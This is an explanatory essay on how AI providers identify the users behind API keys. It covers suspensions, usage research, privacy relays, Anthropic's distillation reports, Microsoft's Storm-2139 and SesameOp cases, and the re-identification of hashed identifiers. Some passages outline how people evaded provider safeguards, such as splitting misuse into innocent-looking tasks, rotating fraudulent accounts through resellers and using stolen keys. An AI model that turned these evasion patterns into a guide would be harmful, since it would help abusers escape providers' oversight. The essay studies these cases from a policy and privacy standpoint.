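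Brown and colleagues also describe a real case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets around the world. Each task looked fairly innocent, and Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic had records that it would lack for a customer's application.

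### Suspending the whole company

A provider that can't tell which user is causing harm may suspend the whole customer organization. OpenAI warns customers of this if they use its cybersecurity models without sending user identifiers.

In the illustration, a seven-day suspension would stop about nine harmful requests and 233,000 harmless ones, if both arrived evenly through the month. Students who had never heard of OpenAI would lose access to their tutor.

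There is still a reasonable case for suspending the whole company. The tutoring company chose not to send codes, and it knows more about its students than OpenAI does. The threat of suspension gives it a reason to watch them. If the company itself were behind the misuse, or were sending false codes, blocking one code would be useless and OpenAI would have to suspend the whole company.

If a provider suspends a tutoring company's shared key, much of the harm falls on the students, who didn't choose how the company labels its requests. The provider ought to have strong evidence before it cuts off 50,000 people, but a shared key leaves it with weak evidence. It may therefore tolerate low-level misuse for a long time, since 20 extra flags would hardly justify shutting down a tutoring service.

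The developer who complained about the moderation tool in *API Policy Violation Warning* had received such a threat. His application had thousands of public users, and OpenAI had emailed him a policy warning with a 14-day deadline. He said that finding the problem, fixing it and releasing the update might take longer than that. He was afraid of losing the models he had customized through OpenAI.

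One developer hadn't been checking every request with the moderation tool, because the check could add up to a second to each answer. He also hadn't been sending user identifiers, but agreed to start when other developers suggested it. He planned to ban users who repeatedly broke the rules, but he needed to identify them first.

He also didn't know what would count as fixing the problem. He asked whether OpenAI would look at the percentage of his requests that broke the policy, and whether it would tell him once he was safe, but nobody in the thread knew. More than a week after the warning, he had made some changes and heard nothing, and he worried that the next email would just say "terminated".

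A later poster in the thread was already sending a code for each user in the old `user` field. OpenAI's warning included an ID, but it matched none of his users and wasn't even in the format he used. Another forum member suggested that somebody had broken into his system and was sending requests with invented codes. OpenAI might instead have quoted one of its internal IDs. The thread doesn't establish where the ID came from, but sending codes hadn't helped him find the offender.

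*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a study of faults in software built on language models, cites this thread and others with titles such as "API Ban from User Abuse". Developers have evidently had this kind of trouble more than once, but a few forum threads aren't enough to tell how common it is.

### Studying how people use a model

Providers also use their records for research, such as studying what people ask AI models to do and how much they supervise the models. This is easiest in a provider's own products. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic could report that about 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people. Without user codes, a provider couldn't tell whether the tutoring company's million requests came from 50,000 students sending 20 each or 500 sending 2,000 each.

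Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much this limits research. It studied how independently people let AI agents work in both Claude Code and the public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow users as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that they were supervising differently, approving fewer steps in advance but stepping in when something went wrong.

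On the public API, Anthropic had "no reliable way" to group separate requests into sessions, so it studied 998,481 individual tool calls, in which an agent uses software to do something such as edit a file or send a message. It could see the context that came with each call, but couldn't reconstruct the longer sequence of actions.

This left some of its findings hard to explain. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step may become impractical when a task has many steps, or that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. To choose between these explanations, Anthropic would need to know how long each person had been using the model, which it can't measure directly on the API.

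The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits 1,000 files is 1,000 times as likely to contribute a given call as one that sends a single email, even if each serves one person. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but this doesn't mean that nearly half of the users were programmers.

User identifiers would solve only part of the problem. If developers sent them consistently, Anthropic could see how long someone had been using an application and whether their habits changed. It still couldn't be sure where one task ended and the next began, because a person can run several agents at once, and it wouldn't know whether someone at the customer's company later checked an agent's work. Some of the most alarming calls seemed to involve stealing data. Anthropic believes many of these were security tests but couldn't confirm this from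 the calls, and an identifier for the tester wouldn't have confirmed it either.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude, also treats API traffic separately. Anthropic first included API traffic in September 2025, in its own chapter, noting that API customers reach Claude through software instead of a web page. It found more coding and office work in API traffic than in its chat product. To analyze where people use Claude, Anthropic relied on conversations from the chat product. Location would be difficult to study through the API because the provider usually sees only the developer's network address.

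Anthropic (2026) still reported the two separately in the June edition. It had also started surveying people about how AI was affecting their work and what they expected from it. A survey can reach some of the people missing from API records, but only those who choose to answer.

Researchers outside the company have had even less access to API traffic. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its usage data through a tool designed to protect privacy. Each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, from either the Claude chat product or Claude Code. Anthropic excluded all data from API, Team and Enterprise customers.

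A lack of user codes can't be the whole explanation, because people on Team and Enterprise plans have accounts with Anthropic. The more likely reason is that business customers' contracts restrict what Anthropic may do with their data. If so, the project would have excluded API traffic even with perfect user codes. A student who asked Claude directly about her chemistry homework could have been in one of the samples, but not if she had asked through a tutoring application built on Claude's API.

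## Cases in which the users behind a key are anonymous

The tutoring company's students are anonymous to OpenAI only because the company leaves out a user identifier it could send. Some other businesses and some criminals hide their users on purpose. The cases differ in why the users are hidden, who could still identify them, and what evidence, if any, led investigators to a person.

### Two services that forward requests

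Duck.ai, a chat service run by the search company DuckDuckGo, lets people use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others without dealing with those companies. DuckDuckGo removes the user's IP address and any other personal metadata from each request before sending it to the model provider, according to its *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, last updated on 1 October 2026. The requests therefore appear to the provider to come from DuckDuckGo.

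For the provider this is much like the tutoring company without user codes, except that the users came for the anonymity.

DuckDuckGo receives her IP address because her device sends it, but says it never passes the address to a provider. If she turns on approximate location, DuckDuckGo uses the address to guess the nearest city, gives the city to the model, and deletes both the guess and the address. An investigator a week later should therefore find no address to match with her question. In its terms, DuckDuckGo also claims that no one, including itself, can tell who submitted a prompt. This depends on DuckDuckGo deleting what it says it deletes, which an outsider can't confirm by reading the terms.

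The best record may be on the student's phone. Duck.ai saves recent chats there unless she opts out, so anyone who can unlock the phone might be able to read them. If she chooses server backup, DuckDuckGo stores an encrypted copy, and only her devices have the key.

For voice chats, DuckDuckGo connects the user to the provider through an encrypted relay that it can't decrypt. The provider hears the user's question but doesn't learn their IP address. Someone who knows the user might still recognize their voice, but according to the terms, neither company keeps a recording after the session.

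DuckDuckGo's agreements require providers to delete the text they receive once they no longer need it to answer, and within 30 days at most, with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance. Some models have stricter terms, including zero data retention. DuckDuckGo promises on one of its help pages that every provider deletes the text immediately, but the terms don't include that promise. A provider could therefore have the full text of a dangerous request with no name attached except DuckDuckGo's.

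Users of Duck.ai still have to follow the providers' usage policies. DuckDuckGo may block prompts or end a user's access, and the company reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. The terms don't explain how DuckDuckGo would keep out a visitor who has no account.

Apple forwards requests to ChatGPT in a similar way. If the student has turned on this feature, she doesn't need a ChatGPT account to have Siri pass on her question. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI then receives the request and any attachments, her time zone, country, device type and language, and the feature she was using. Apple hides her IP address and sends her general location instead, partly so that OpenAI can prevent fraud.

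OpenAI is not allowed to store her request or its answer unless the law requires it. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* confirms that the company stores no requests from people without an account. A user code would therefore be of limited use. Even if Apple sent the same code on Monday and Tuesday, OpenAI could not compare the two days' questions because it would not have kept Monday's, though it could in principle keep a bare count of flags.

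Apple may know more about her than OpenAI does, since it made her phone and probably has an account for her. But Apple says that it collects only limited information about these exchanges, such as their number and approximate size, and that it doesn't tie what it logs through Siri to her Apple Account. If she connects a ChatGPT account, she gives up her anonymity, and OpenAI may log her requests under that account. Pplware's *iOS 27 esconde um segredo* (2026) reported that in September 2026 ChatGPT was still the only outside model that Siri offered in a near-final version of Apple's next Mac system, although a developer had found hidden support for Claude.

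Neither DuckDuckGo nor Apple describes tracing anyone through these services. The next cases do involve investigations.

### Anthropic's report on 24,000 accounts

The tutoring company's 50,000 users look like one customer. In February 2026, Anthropic described the opposite case, in which a few organizations looked like thousands of customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. The laboratories had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic objected that they had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Distillation itself is a common and legitimate technique, which Anthropic uses to make smaller versions of its own models.

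Those restrictions also explain why the users were hidden. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the laboratories couldn't have opened accounts in their own names.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
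| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work by AI agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic says the laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

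Anthropic doesn't explain how these 20,000 accounts overlap with the 24,000. If most of them are the same, most of the accounts in the report may also have served people who had no connection to the laboratories. Someone who bought cheap access to Claude from a reseller could have shared an account with DeepSeek without knowing it.

The 16 million exchanges can't have been spread evenly over the 24,000 accounts. An even split would give each account fewer than 700, which needn't attract attention when the tutoring company sends a million a month. But Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each.

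Single prompts could look harmless too. In Anthropic's example, which is close to prompts it saw repeatedly, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The experimental monitor that groups similar requests from different users is based on the same idea.

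Repetition can show that accounts belong together and suggest what they are for, but it can't identify the laboratory behind them. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories by combining network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic claims high confidence in all three attributions.

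Anthropic claims that it used request metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as the time or the network address, and it doesn't normally include a person's name. Anthropic doesn't specify what it found or name the researchers. It may have withheld these details to avoid teaching others what to hide, but without them readers can't judge how strong the match was.

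Anthropic detected the MiniMax operation while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A single organization changing its plans would explain this well, but ordinary customers also try new models, and a reseller could have switched all of its customers at once. Anthropic's comparison of the traffic with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence that MiniMax in particular was responsible, though Anthropic doesn't show which dates it compared.

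### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published its conclusions, some totals and the kinds of evidence it had used, but not the accounts, addresses, payment records or metadata. Outsiders can look up when MiniMax released its models or who works at Moonshot, but they can't compare either with the traffic. They also can't check how Anthropic separated the laboratories' requests from those of the resellers' other customers, and the figure of 16 million depends on that.

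Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* pointed out that American companies such as OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek without a detailed explanation, and that Anthropic had given one. However, the details are Anthropic's account of its own records.

Anthropic also had a political interest in the story. It has long supported limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and it argued that these limits were working better than they seemed because the laboratories' progress depended partly on what they took from American models. VentureBeat noted this interest and the fact that the corroborating partners were unnamed, and made its conclusions conditional on Anthropic's account being accurate. Anthropic's interest makes the missing data more important, though it doesn't make the findings false.

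A lawsuit would have given the laboratories a chance to contest the evidence. VentureBeat suggested that weak legal remedies might explain why Anthropic presented the matter as a national security issue. It's unclear whether anyone holds a copyright in a model's answers. Breach of contract is a simpler claim, but it's hard to enforce against a foreign company that used fraudulent accounts and resellers.

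CNN asked all three laboratories for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply from any of them. According to the story, DeepSeek had also not yet commented publicly on similar allegations that OpenAI had sent to a US House committee. This leaves only one side's account, though the laboratories' silence isn't an admission.

Weeks before Anthropic's report, Google described the same kind of activity. According to The Hacker News, Google said it had disrupted attempts to use more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models. This makes it more plausible that such campaigns happen, but it doesn't help establish who ran the ones against Claude.

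In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China, among them Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation attacks on Claude. The operation it attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times February's total for all three laboratories. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's article, the operators also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys.

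### Chatbot users who didn't know they were using Claude

In one of the September allegations, the users had done nothing to hide their identities. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories diverted their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as their own. If this is true, the laboratories were running unauthorized chatbots on a commercial model.

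Suppose an official logs in to such a chatbot under his own name and asks it to improve a confidential memo. The laboratory knows who he is, but Anthropic receives the memo from an account that seems to belong to someone else, and the official doesn't know that an American company has a copy. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic said the practice had exposed sensitive military and government data. Presumably Anthropic could tell from the text what sort of people had written it.

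If the official had asked about a dangerous virus instead, Anthropic could have banned the fraudulent account, but only the laboratory could have connected the question to him. ClawBeat also mentions that some operators fed Claude old conversations between their own models and their users, so a laboratory's program might have sent the request, possibly long after the official typed the words in it.

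### Stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. Thieves had stolen the keys from companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, says that there were thousands of images and that exactly how the thieves obtained all of the keys is unknown.

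When Microsoft confirms abuse on its Azure OpenAI service, it normally emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. A customer whose key was stolen can't explain the images made with it, but can say that its own staff had no reason to make them. That may be enough for Microsoft to investigate a theft instead of the customer.

Microsoft calls the group behind the thefts Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides the group into people who created the tools, people who supplied access to others, often for payment, and people who used that access. The users often made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. They were customers of an illicit service built on a commercial AI model, and Microsoft's records listed their requests under the companies whose keys had been stolen.

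In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people it couldn't yet name, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. After the court unsealed the case in January, Microsoft watched people in the group's online channels begin guessing who the defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members then emailed those lawyers to blame one another.

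By the end of February, Microsoft had named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft accused all four of creating tools or supplying access. Of the seven people it accused of using the service, it knew four only by online aliases and the other three only by the countries where they seemed to live. According to one email to its lawyers, a single service had more than 3,500 users. If that was right, Microsoft had found very few of them. Investigators could study the operators' websites and published software, but an ordinary user might leave little except prompts.

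The suppliers could have known more about the users than Microsoft did. According to the complaint, their software logged prompts and kept copies of the images. The images also carried a mark that, where it survived, identified Azure OpenAI as their source but did not identify the user who requested them.

These are Microsoft's allegations, and some of the evidence it made public is weak. One screenshot shows anonymous posts that connect an alias with a LinkedIn profile. Members of a quarrelling group might be mistaken, or might want to get a rival into trouble. But Microsoft says it also learned identities through its own investigation and the court process, so it may have better evidence than it published. A defendant who appears in court can challenge Microsoft's evidence, while Anthropic's report provides no similar way to challenge its claims.

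### A key inside malicious software

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders found a malicious program carrying an OpenAI API key on an organization's computers, which intruders had occupied for several months. The program used OpenAI's service to pick up commands from the intruders and return the results, without asking a model any questions, according to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025). *SesameOp* concluded that the purpose was long-term spying.

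Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified and disabled the key and its associated account. OpenAI found that the account had made only limited API calls and had never used a model. Content monitoring would therefore have had no dangerous question to flag, and the evidence came from the victim's computers.

Microsoft doesn't name the intruders or the account's owner, and says only that the intruders were believed to have used the account. A verified account would have given investigators someone to ask, but that person might have been another victim.

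### Three kinds of anonymity

The company that runs the model doesn't know who any of these users are, but the developer or another intermediary knows who some of them are.

- **Anonymous to the provider.** The provider can't name the user, but the developer can. The tutoring company's students are in this position, and so is the official whose chatbot secretly used Claude.
- **Anonymous to the developer.** The developer can't name the user. It may never have asked, as with a free preview, or it may have deleted what it received, as DuckDuckGo says it does. Someone else might still know, such as a company that sold the user access.
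- **Anonymous to everyone.** Nobody who could be asked has a record that leads to the user. This is difficult to prove, because it would mean ruling out every record, including those on the user's own device.

A user can be anonymous to the developer but not to the provider. If a visitor signs her name to a question on a tutoring site that keeps no logs, the provider may have her name while the developer has nothing. Users can also gain or lose anonymity over time. DuckDuckGo handles a user's address briefly and says that nobody there can identify her afterward. The suppliers in the Storm-2139 case were unknown defendants at first and lost their anonymity when others talked.

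| Case | Why the users are hidden | Who could still name them | What led investigators to someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai | The service offers privacy | DuckDuckGo briefly; later perhaps someone with the user's device | No case described |
| ChatGPT through Apple, without an account | The service offers privacy | Possibly Apple | No case described |
| Accounts used for distillation | Anthropic bars these customers and this use | The laboratories, perhaps the resellers | Payment, network and behavioral evidence, and request metadata |
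| Chatbots that secretly used Claude | The laboratories hid where the answers came from | The laboratories | No individual user named |
| Storm-2139 | The users had stolen access, and many made prohibited images | The suppliers, if their records were good enough | Website seizure, online talk, tips and the court process |
| SesameOp | The intruders were spying | The intruders, perhaps someone connected with the account | A key in the malicious program led to an account |

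### What payments, addresses and behavior can prove

If no one sends an accurate user identifier, a provider can look for other details that several accounts share. A shared payment card is good evidence that the accounts are connected, and a card in the real user's name could identify that person. But a stolen card leads to its owner, much as the stolen Azure keys led to Microsoft's customers.

Network addresses have a similar weakness. Accounts that connect from one address may belong to one laboratory, or to one reseller with hundreds of unrelated customers. Behavior can show that the accounts are being used together for the same purpose. Although it rarely reveals a name, it can also narrow down the suspects, since few organizations have a use for millions of answers suited to training a model.

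This evidence is most useful for linking accounts to one another, which may be all a provider needs to ban them together. To name whoever is behind the accounts, the provider needs at least one connection to something outside its own traffic, such as a staff profile, a public product plan, a seized website or an informant. Anthropic and Microsoft both relied on such connections.

Several matches can also be weaker evidence than they seem if they are not independent. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a suspicious account belongs to a certain laboratory. The account shares a payment card, a network address and a daily pattern of activity with accounts she has already attributed to that laboratory, and each match is ten times as likely if the account is the laboratory's as if it isn't. If the three matches are independent, the odds become (1/20) × 10 × 10 × 10, or 50 to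 1, a probability of about 98%.

But one reseller may have opened all of these accounts, paid for them with one card and run them from one set of machines on one schedule. In that case, the three matches have a single cause and should count only once, so the odds are (1/20) × 10, or 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the problem applies to the February report, because Anthropic says the resellers mixed different customers' traffic. Metadata that matches a laboratory's own staff would be much harder to explain through a shared reseller, but unfortunately Anthropic said little about it.

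### Where a declared user code would have helped

A user identifier would be most useful at the two lawful services, which have no evident reason to send a false one. DuckDuckGo could send a session ID for each visit, which would let a provider block one visitor without blocking the rest. But a lasting identifier would require DuckDuckGo to store some information about each user, and people use the service because the company says it won't do that.

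A truthful code from the resellers would have helped Anthropic even more, by showing that one customer was behind requests on thousands of accounts. But the resellers' business depended on hiding that customer, so any code they sent would probably have been false. Similarly, the laboratories that allegedly diverted their users' prompts could have sent an accurate code for every user, but doing so would have helped to expose them.

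Someone who steals a key has no reason to supply a real code. A missing or unknown code might expose the theft sooner and help clear the customer, though it wouldn't identify the thief.

The SesameOp account never sent a request to a model, so there was no end user's prompt to label with a user identifier. OpenAI needed only the API key in the malicious program to find the account and shut it down.

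## What a hashed identifier reveals about a user

OpenAI asks developers to hash a username or email address before using it as a safety identifier, "to avoid sending us any identifying information". The hash hides the user's name from a casual reader. Whether it also stops someone trying to identify the user depends on how the developer makes the hash, which OpenAI's advice doesn't cover.

### How a hash works

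A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any text into a string of a set length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning `2cf24dba`, and "Hello" with a capital H into a different 64-character string beginning `185f8db3`. Every computer that runs SHA-256 on "hello" gets the same result, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation.

This makes a hash convenient as a user code. The tutoring company can recompute the student's code whenever she logs in and get the same one, as long as it writes her address the same way each time. If one part of its software keeps her capital letters and another converts them to lowercase, she will have two codes.

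However, someone can find out whose hash it is without working backwards, by hashing an address they already have and checking whether the result matches. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, warned about this in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). They cited Ed Felten, a former FTC chief technologist, who wrote in 2012 that guessing could recover a Social Security number from its hash in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and said it now takes seconds.

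A Social Security number has nine digits, so an attacker has at most a billion to hash and compare. There are too many possible email addresses to try them all, but a list of real ones is enough. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes a second, so it can get through 100 million addresses in 100 seconds. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019) lists both methods, brute force and dictionary search, among the main attacks. A classmate who suspects that a hash belongs to a particular student needs to test only that student's address.

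### One address in two applications

Suppose the student also keeps a symptom diary in an application that another company built on the same provider's model. She registered for both as test@example.com, and both companies hash the address with SHA-256 and nothing else:

```
Tutoring application:  SHA-256("test@example.com")  =  973dfe46...
Symptom diary:         SHA-256("test@example.com")  =  973dfe46...
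```

If two companies send the provider the same hashed identifier under separate API keys, the provider could connect what each company's traffic reveals about the user. For example, it could work out that a person with chemistry homework in one company's traffic also has a tremor in her left hand, even though neither company meant to reveal this and neither knows about the other.

OpenAI also has a list of email addresses, from people with ChatGPT accounts. If the student has a ChatGPT account under the same address, OpenAI could hash that address and connect both applications to her name. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this, and it asks for hashes because it doesn't want identities, but hashing wouldn't prevent this matching.

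The FTC accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of giving Facebook hashed email addresses while knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this information to target advertisements. Hashing offered little protection because Facebook already had the email addresses of a large part of the population.

A gateway can send the same code to more than one provider. Vercel forwards one value to whichever provider handles the request, so OpenAI and Anthropic could both end up with `973dfe46...`, and a thief who stole records from both could link them. OpenRouter sends its own hashed identity instead. It doesn't explain whether it mixes in something specific to each customer, which would determine whether the student's two codes still match.

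Hashing an internal account number avoids most of these problems. Anyone can hash the numbers from 1 to 50,000 and discover that a code stands for account 17, but only the tutoring company knows who has account 17. If another company also has an account 17, both companies would get the same code, so a provider could still confuse their users.

### Keyed hashes and random codes

A developer can prevent all this by adding a secret to the recipe. The secret, or key, is a long random string that stays on the developer's server, and the result is a keyed hash. HMAC is a standard way of making one:

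```
Tutoring application:  HMAC(secret A, "test@example.com")  =  one code
Symptom diary:         HMAC(secret B, "test@example.com")  =  an unrelated code
```

The provider can't tell that the two codes belong to the same person. Someone with a list of addresses can't check them against the codes without also guessing the secret. A secret of 256 random bits has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try.

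Adding the application's name instead of a secret would make the codes differ between the two applications, but anyone who guessed the name could still recompute them.

The developer could also generate a random code when the student registers and store it beside her account. Nobody could then recompute the code from her address, because the two have no mathematical connection. The law firm Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* describes stored tables and cryptographic techniques such as keyed hashes as the usual ways of replacing names with codes.

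| What the developer sends | Can the provider link one person across applications? | Can someone with a list of addresses find the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of the email address | Yes, if both applications use the same recipe | Yes |
| Plain hash of the account number | No, and it may link two strangers by mistake | No |
| Keyed hash, with a different secret in each application | No | Only if the secret leaks |
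| Random code in a stored table | No | Only if the table leaks |

The last two rows differ mainly in upkeep. If the tutoring company replaces its secret, every student's code changes at once, and blocks on the old codes no longer stop anyone. A random code stays the same even if the secret or the student's email address changes. But the company has to protect the table that links codes to students, and if it loses that table, it can't tell which student a warning from OpenAI is about.

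### Privacy across applications and blocks across applications

A keyed hash also prevents a provider from matching a user across applications, which it might want to do after blocking someone. If OpenAI blocks someone's code at the tutoring company and that person moves to a rival tutoring application, the rival will send a different code, and OpenAI will have no reason to connect the two. If both companies sent plain hashes of the same email address, OpenAI could recognize the person at the first request.

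That recognition depends on the same match that linked the chemistry homework to the tremor. With a simple code, a provider can't recognize a blocked user without also being able to link other users' requests in this way. The developer has to create the code before anyone knows which users will misbehave, so all 50,000 students would give up some privacy to let the provider follow the few it blocks.

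The provider might gain little in return. Developers may hash usernames, email addresses or account numbers, so the same person's hashes from different companies often wouldn't match. A blocked person who registers with another email address also gets a new hash, whichever hashing method the developer uses. Plain hashes would mostly help the provider catch blocked people who hadn't tried to hide.

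They would also spread mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly blocked the vaccine researcher in her literature assistant and applied the block everywhere, she might lose access to her symptom diary too, and the company that runs the diary couldn't explain why.

For an ordinary application, a keyed hash or a random code is the better choice. A provider that thinks a dangerous model justifies tracking people across applications could ask for a shared code openly, so that users would at least know about it. The provider shouldn't get one by accident because a programmer picked the simplest hash.

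### What the text gives away

Even a perfect code hides nothing that the student types, and she can gradually reveal who she is without ever giving her name.

Suppose she mentions her school in March, and 100 of the company's 50,000 students go there. In April she complains about her final exams, which one in five of those students are taking. In May she asks for help with an essay about playing the bassoon, which perhaps one student in 100 does. If these facts are independent, the expected number of students who fit all three is 100 × 1/5 × 1/100, or 0.2. She is therefore probably the only one, and a teacher who saw the three messages together would know who wrote them.

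The code links the messages. A code that stays the same lets a provider notice misuse spread over many visits, but it also collects the clues to an honest student's identity. If the company sent a new session code on each visit, the three clues would be in separate records.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that the more a record contains about a person, the more likely it is to be unique. The EDPB adds that most known techniques for re-identifying people already run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to make them even cheaper.

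### Anonymous, pseudonymous and identified data

Data about the student can be in one of three states:

- **Identified.** Her name or email address is attached to her question.
- **Pseudonymous.** A code replaces her name, and somebody can still turn the code back into a name.
- **Anonymous.** Nobody has a realistic way of connecting the data to her. A count of last week's chemistry questions is usually anonymous.

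A question with a keyed hash attached is pseudonymous, since the tutoring company can look up the student. Removing the hash wouldn't necessarily make the question anonymous, because the text might still identify her.

FTC staff write that data is anonymous only when it "can never be associated back to a person". The EDPB is less strict and allows some chance of identifying someone, as long as that chance is insignificant in reality.

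### The European court case on coded comments

The distinction matters in Europe because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning data about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. It is harder to say whether a provider holds personal data when the data is pseudonymous. In the student's case, the provider has the questions and a code, and another company can turn the code into a name.

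The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation* (2025), a short summary of the draft guidelines it adopted in early 2025, calls pseudonymised data personal even when another party keeps the additional information needed to identify the person. Google (2025) objected that the EDPB had adopted the draft three weeks before an adviser to the EU's top court published his opinion in a case on the same question, and that the draft conflicted with that opinion.

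The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that case, EDPS v SRB, in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether it should compensate them. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB first replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to the commenters. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

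The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court's press release, reports three findings that bear on user codes:

- A personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so the comments related to their authors.
- Pseudonymous data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases. Depending on the circumstances, the codes may really prevent a recipient from identifying anybody.
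- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original collector can do. The SRB could identify the authors, so the duty applied to it whatever Deloitte could find out.

In *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It did not rule that the comments were anonymous in Deloitte's hands. The dispute fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB relies on the Court's reasoning in its 2026 draft on the GDPR.

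### What this means for the developer

The tutoring company knows who its students are, so the questions and codes are fairly clearly personal data for the company, however good the hashing is. If European law applies, the company has to tell students that an AI provider will receive their questions. After the SRB judgment, it can't avoid this by arguing that the provider won't know their names.

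Pseudonyms are still worthwhile. The EDPB points out that they reduce security risks and can make it easier to justify processing the data under the GDPR. It gives the example of a medical advice app whose quality-control team sees only pseudonyms. If a patient received wrong advice, the team sends the pseudonym and a message to colleagues who can look up the patient. OpenAI's notices to developers work similarly, except that the two teams are in different companies.

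The company should be careful about what it promises. Vercel tells developers that a safety identifier shows which user made a request "without sending anything that identifies that person". A developer who copied that statement into a privacy policy while sending plain hashes of email addresses would make the kind of claim FTC staff warned about. They wrote that "the opacity of an identifier cannot be an excuse for improper use or disclosure".

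A secret key wouldn't fully answer the FTC's concern, which is also about tracking. In 2015 the agency brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers in stores using hashes of a number their phones broadcast. The FTC complained that the hash was still a lasting, unique identifier. In later cases against Premom and InMarket, it objected to advertising and device identifiers that could be used to track a person over time. A keyed hash is also a lasting identifier, though it identifies the student within only one application.

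The FTC staff statement is about misleading privacy claims and doesn't forbid hashing. A developer who tells students plainly that it sends a code it can connect to their accounts is in a much better position than one who calls the data anonymous.

### What this means for the provider

The provider's position under the GDPR depends first on whom it is acting for. When OpenAI only answers the student's question for the tutoring company, it is probably a processor, a business that handles data for someone else. Under the EDPB's draft, whether data is personal for a processor depends on whether it is personal for the processor's client. The tutoring company can identify the student, so the data would be personal for OpenAI too, even if OpenAI had no way of finding her name.

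When OpenAI chooses to search requests for misuse, it may be acting for its own purposes. If so, what matters is what OpenAI could find out from the identifier. If the identifier is a plain hash of an email address, OpenAI could hash the addresses it already has and look for a match. The EDPB counts easily reversed pseudonyms among the simple cases of data that isn't anonymous.

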